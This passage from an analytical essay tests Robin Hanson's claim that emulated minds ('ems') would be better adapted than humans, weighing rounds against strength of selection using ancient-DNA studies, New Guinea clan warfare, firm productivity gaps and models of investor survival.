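The low birth rates are well documented, but Hanson does not measure how well adapted foragers or farmers were. He infers it mainly from how slowly their world changed. About fifteen years later, he wrote in *Dreamtime Drift* that he had overlooked how fast cultures now change from within, and had not thought much about how hard and painful it might be to make selection strong again.

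### Generations in each era

Hanson's explanation depends on how much selection happens during a given amount of change, so the number of rounds per economic doubling matters as much as the number per era. The table uses his rounded doubling times and generations of 25 years. The em rows assume a speed-up of 1,000, an economy that doubles every month and an era of one to two years.

| Era | What counts as a round | Rounds in the era | Rounds per doubling of output |
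|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Human generation | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Farming | Human generation | 400 | 40 |
| Industry | Human generation | 10 | 0.6 |
| Ems | Career of a subjective century | 10 to 20 | 0.8 |
| Ems | New template every five subjective years | 200 to 400 | 17 |

The em era looks like the industrial era if we count rounds of selection in careers. Each has only ten or twenty rounds, and the economy doubles more than once in the time one set of workers replaces another. If today's maladaptation were due entirely to too few generations per doubling, ems would be about as badly adapted as we are. The em era looks more like the farming era if we count in templates, though Hanson thinks that era was also too short for full adaptation.

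Yet Hanson expects ems to be much better adapted than people are now, because selection would be stronger. He expects the em economy to eliminate less productive workers, firms and practices more quickly than ours does, and with wages near subsistence, nobody would have much wealth to absorb mistakes. An em's earnings would also pay for its copies, whereas in rich countries today the link between earnings and children is weak or reversed. Ten generations of industry may have made people genetically less suited to an industrial economy.

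Ems would therefore remove one of Hanson's two causes of maladaptation, the cushion of wealth, but not the other, rapid change. Whether removing one cause is enough depends on how strong selection must be to make up for so few rounds.

### What ten thousand years did to human genes

Ancient DNA now gives a direct measure of how fast selection moved human genes during farming. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, who lived over a span of 18,000 years, together with 6,438 modern people. For each of 9.7 million genetic variants, they tested whether its frequency had risen or fallen steadily over time, beyond what migration and shared ancestry would explain. Their model is the share equation applied to genes:

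**ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = constant + s × t + ancestry and chance**

Here p is the variant's frequency, s is the strength of selection and t is time in units of two generations, or 58 years. The study found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted. The median strength was 0.86 per cent, or an advantage of about 0.43 per cent per generation in the terms used for ems. At that rate, a variant would take ten thousand years to rise from 10 to 33 per cent of the population and about 93,000 years to rise from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent.

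The strongest cases moved much faster. A variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease rose from near zero to about 20 per cent over the last 4,000 years, or roughly 140 generations, presumably because it protected against some infection.

Selection also changed traits that depend on many genetic variants with small effects. A person's polygenic score adds up thousands of variants, each weighted by its association with a trait in people living today. Over ten thousand years, scores that predict body fat fell by about 1.0 standard deviation, and scores that predict household income rose by 1.1. One standard deviation in 345 generations is about 0.003 per generation, nearly forty times slower than the change in the Siberian foxes. Ten em careers of selection at the foxes' pace would therefore move a trait about as far as these scores moved in ten thousand years of farming.

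The behavioural scores need the most caution. Nobody in the Bronze Age had a household income in the modern sense, and Akbari and colleagues could not identify the ancient trait that selection had acted on. The variants behind the income, schooling and intelligence scores overlap heavily with those that affect diabetes risk, so selection on metabolism might explain part of the change. Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago, and selection has lowered the schooling score in Iceland over the last century.

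Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) judged that people's social instincts barely changed genetically during the farming era. They thought complex societies grew through institutions that worked around a psychology evolved for tribes, which is close to Hanson's account. The new data weaken the claim that nothing changed, but a shift of one standard deviation or less in a score of uncertain meaning is still compatible with their view that little did.

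Researchers also disagree about how much selection the DNA shows. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 people from five regions of the world and found 31 clear signals. They used smaller samples and different methods, so their count does not directly contradict Akbari's 479. But 20 of the 38 places in the genome that earlier studies had reported outside the main immune region failed to meet Akbari's threshold, which is a reason to wait for others to check the 479.

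Selection often changed direction. One variant that makes tuberculosis much more likely in people with two copies rose from almost zero to 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3 per cent. The rise took about 200 generations, as many rounds of selection as template training would allow in one year of the em era. About a third of the favoured variants began as new mutations and are roughly ten times older than steady selection at the measured strength would imply. By the same estimates, steady selection caused only about 2 per cent of all the changes in frequency, and migration, chance and selection that kept changing direction caused the rest.

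### Competition between clans in New Guinea

Culture can change faster than genes because people can drop a custom without dying. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated how quickly competition between groups could spread a custom that helps the group but disadvantages its individual members. They used anthropologists' records of warfare in New Guinea to count how many clans disappeared.

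Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* summarises how often clans disappeared. Among the Mae Enga, whose wars killed about 35 per cent of men, 18 per cent of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation. Across the peoples studied, the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7 per cent. Soltis and his colleagues concluded that one custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years, or 20 to 40 generations, to spread.

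The share equation gives a similar answer if the custom protects a clan completely, so that only clans without it disappear, and if surviving clans of both kinds fill the empty land in proportion to their numbers.

| Clans lost per generation | Generations for the custom to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of clans | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 per cent (lowest) | 272 | 6,800 |
| 16.7 per cent (median) | 24 | 600 |
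| 18 per cent (Mae Enga) | 22 | 550 |
| 31.3 per cent (highest) | 12 | 290 |

These are best cases, since bad luck and bad ground also destroy clans with good customs. Richerson and colleagues point out that the records also contain little information about which customs helped clans survive. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on how fast a custom could spread, not an observed rate. Richerson and colleagues give a better-documented example from southern Sudan. The Nuer paid for brides in a way that kept larger tribes together, so they could field larger war parties than the neighbouring Dinka. They expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

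Twenty to forty rounds would take two to four calendar years, longer than Hanson's era, if each round lasted a kilo-em's career. They would take five to ten weeks if a new template were introduced every five subjective years.

Most members of a defeated clan survived, fled to relatives in other clans and adopted their hosts' customs. War therefore selected among customs but hardly among genes, which the refugees took with them. An em lineage that lost its customers, by contrast, would lose its hardware, and its inherited temperament would disappear from the workforce. Competition between em lineages would therefore select on the whole mind, including traits that a human refugee would have kept.

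Turchin adds that intense competition may change very little when the competitors share a culture. New Guinea still has more than a thousand languages, because clans mostly fight neighbours who share their language and much of their culture. Whichever clan wins, the shared customs survive. Hanson expects most em wages to go to copies of about a thousand people. Two firms staffed by copies of the same few people could bankrupt each other without changing the mix of values in the workforce.

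### How much strength makes up for few rounds

Under the share equation, twice the advantage makes up for half the rounds. The next table starts every favoured type at 1 per cent.

| Case | Advantage per round | Rounds | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical selected gene variant, ten thousand years | 0.43 per cent | 345 | 4 per cent |
| The same variant, industrial era | 0.43 per cent | 10 | 1.04 per cent |
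| Custom that fully protects a clan, median New Guinea losses | 20 per cent | 10 | 6 per cent |
| Em lineage, by careers | 10 per cent | 10 | 2.5 per cent |
| Em lineage, by careers | Twofold | 10 | 91 per cent |
| Em lineage, by templates | 1 per cent | 200 | 7 per cent |
| Em lineage, by templates | 10 per cent | 200 | More than 99.9 per cent |

An em lineage would need an advantage of only 16 per cent per career to spread as much in ten careers as a typical selected gene variant did during the whole farming era. But such variants remained a minority. To bring a rare type close to dominance in ten careers, employers would have to double its numbers relative to its rivals in each career.

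Hanson's expectation is therefore reasonable if em employers respond sharply to differences between workers, but doubtful if they respond as sluggishly as human markets often do. Good evidence on human markets exists for both firms and investors.

### Productivity gaps between firms

Competition does not remove less productive firms quickly enough to make firms that produce the same thing about equally good at it. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2011) reviews studies that compare American factories within narrowly defined industries. A factory at the 90th percentile makes almost twice as much from the same measured labour, machines and materials as one at the 10th percentile. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average gaps of more than five to one in China and India.

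A twofold gap between producers is far larger than the 3 per cent edge that could settle an em labour market in a few rounds if landlords and employers responded sharply enough. Some of the gap is probably measurement error, since official records miss differences in the quality of workers and machines. To the extent the gap is real, customers and investors leave a good deal of business with poor producers for years.

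Factories do not stay at the top or bottom for ever, though. Studies that follow them find that a factory typically keeps 60 to 80 per cent of its lead or lag from one year to the next. At 80 per cent, a lead halves in about three years, and the overall spread stays constant only if each year's new differences are about 60 per cent as large as the existing spread. A wide gap can therefore persist under fairly strong selection, as long as mistakes, inventions and changes of management keep creating new gaps. An em economy that doubled every month would also create new differences quickly, so its workers could be far from the best available type even if employers replaced them promptly.

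Syverson's study of ready-mixed concrete shows that selection is stronger where customers can switch easily. Concrete sets within hours, so each plant serves only nearby builders, and he could compare several hundred local markets in the United States. Where plants were close together, average productivity was higher and varied less between plants, because builders could switch suppliers and the worst plants could not survive. Em cities would be extreme cases of dense markets, since kilo-ems could meet customers across a city without delay and office work would not need to be physically delivered.

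Later evidence suggests that competition does not always intensify as an economy advances. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that productivity differences between American firms had grown since the 1980s, while firms' hiring had become less responsive to them. In the share equation, the productivity gap widened but each percentage point of it moved fewer jobs.

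An experiment in India helps explain why good management practices fail to spread. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen textile plants near Mumbai free consulting on basics such as recording defects, maintaining machines and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year compared with the control plants. Many owners had not known of the practices or had not believed they would be profitable. Better-run firms had also failed to push out the others, partly because owners trusted only close relatives to manage a plant, so the number of suitable male relatives limited a firm's growth. An em owner could remove this limit by staffing every plant with copies of itself or of one manager it trusted.

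### Investors who are wrong for centuries

Economists once argued that markets need not worry about irrational investors, because they would lose their money to better-informed ones. Hongjun Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, calculated how long that would take. His model contains investors who differ in patience, in aversion to risk and in their beliefs about growth, and who never correct those beliefs. Whoever has the lowest survival index eventually owns almost everything:

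**survival index = impatience + risk aversion × growth + ½ × (error ÷ volatility)²**

Impatience is the yearly rate at which an investor discounts the future, growth is the economy's long-run growth rate, and error is the investor's mistake about that growth rate. Yan found that, for plausible values, substantially irrational investors would take hundreds of years to lose half their share of wealth.

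A simple version with two investors shows why. They are equally patient and have the simplest kind of risk aversion (logarithmic utility), but one overestimates the market's yearly return. The figures below are not Yan's and assume that returns vary by 15 per cent a year.

| Overestimate of yearly return | Years for the mistaken investor's wealth to halve relative to the other's | Years until the average loss exceeds ordinary luck |
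|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 310 | 900 |
| 1.5 points | 140 | 400 |
| 3 points | 35 | 100 |
| 6 points | 9 | 25 |

The penalty is proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error makes selection four times slower. The last column matters even more for values, because with an error of 1.5 points the mistaken investor has a fair chance of being ahead after a century, and anyone who copied the richer of the two would often copy the mistaken one.

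The formula also shows that selection on results can preserve a fault. An error of 1.5 points puts an investor at a disadvantage of half a percentage point a year, so one who makes that error but discounts the future at a rate half a point lower will keep up indefinitely. If em lineages competed by accumulating wealth, selection for patience could also spread false beliefs, just as copying the best accountant might spread her love of opera.

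If the fortunes of em companies changed a thousand times as quickly as those of human companies, 140 years of market history would pass in about seven weeks, though returns that depended on physical construction would come more slowly. If both investors were ems, a lender could also save copies of them and test them on thousands of past or simulated markets at once, which is not possible with Yan's investors. These tests would help only as far as the simulations resembled the future market.

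### Frictions that copying removes and frictions that stay

Copying would remove several obstacles that slowed change in these human cases. A successful clan needed a generation to raise enough people to settle new land, while a successful em lineage could fill vacant hardware in seconds. The Indian textile firms had to teach good practice plant by plant to managers who doubted it, but a copied manager would already know it and believe in it. Low training costs would also leave worse incumbents with little protection from competitors.

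Measurements of performance would still be noisy in any work whose results depend on a few large events. Testing copies side by side would not help much, because a thousand copies of a chief executive cannot each run the same company through the same year, and simulated companies would only partly replace the real one. Selection on values would therefore probably be weakest among the ems who made the largest decisions.

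Reputation could speed up selection or slow it down. Each new copy of a known em would start with its lineage's reputation, so a successful lineage could expand faster than any human professional. But Hanson also expects members of the leading lineages to know one another well and to discriminate against less common ones. A newcomer who is 3 per cent better gains nothing until somebody hires her, and a customer who demands a 10 per cent discount for an unfamiliar name would more than cancel her advantage.

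Politics might slow selection the most, because those who are losing have a reason to stop it. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of lineages to dominate the politics of em firms and cities, with high costs from lobbying and repeated policy changes. He also thinks nepotism would be a worse problem than it is among human families, since a manager could fill a department with copies of itself. Firms would need strong rules against it, and rival lineages would have to enforce those rules on one another. Where enforcement failed, competition would continue but favour lineages that were good at forming coalitions and hiring their own copies, and their values might not be the ones that make workers productive.
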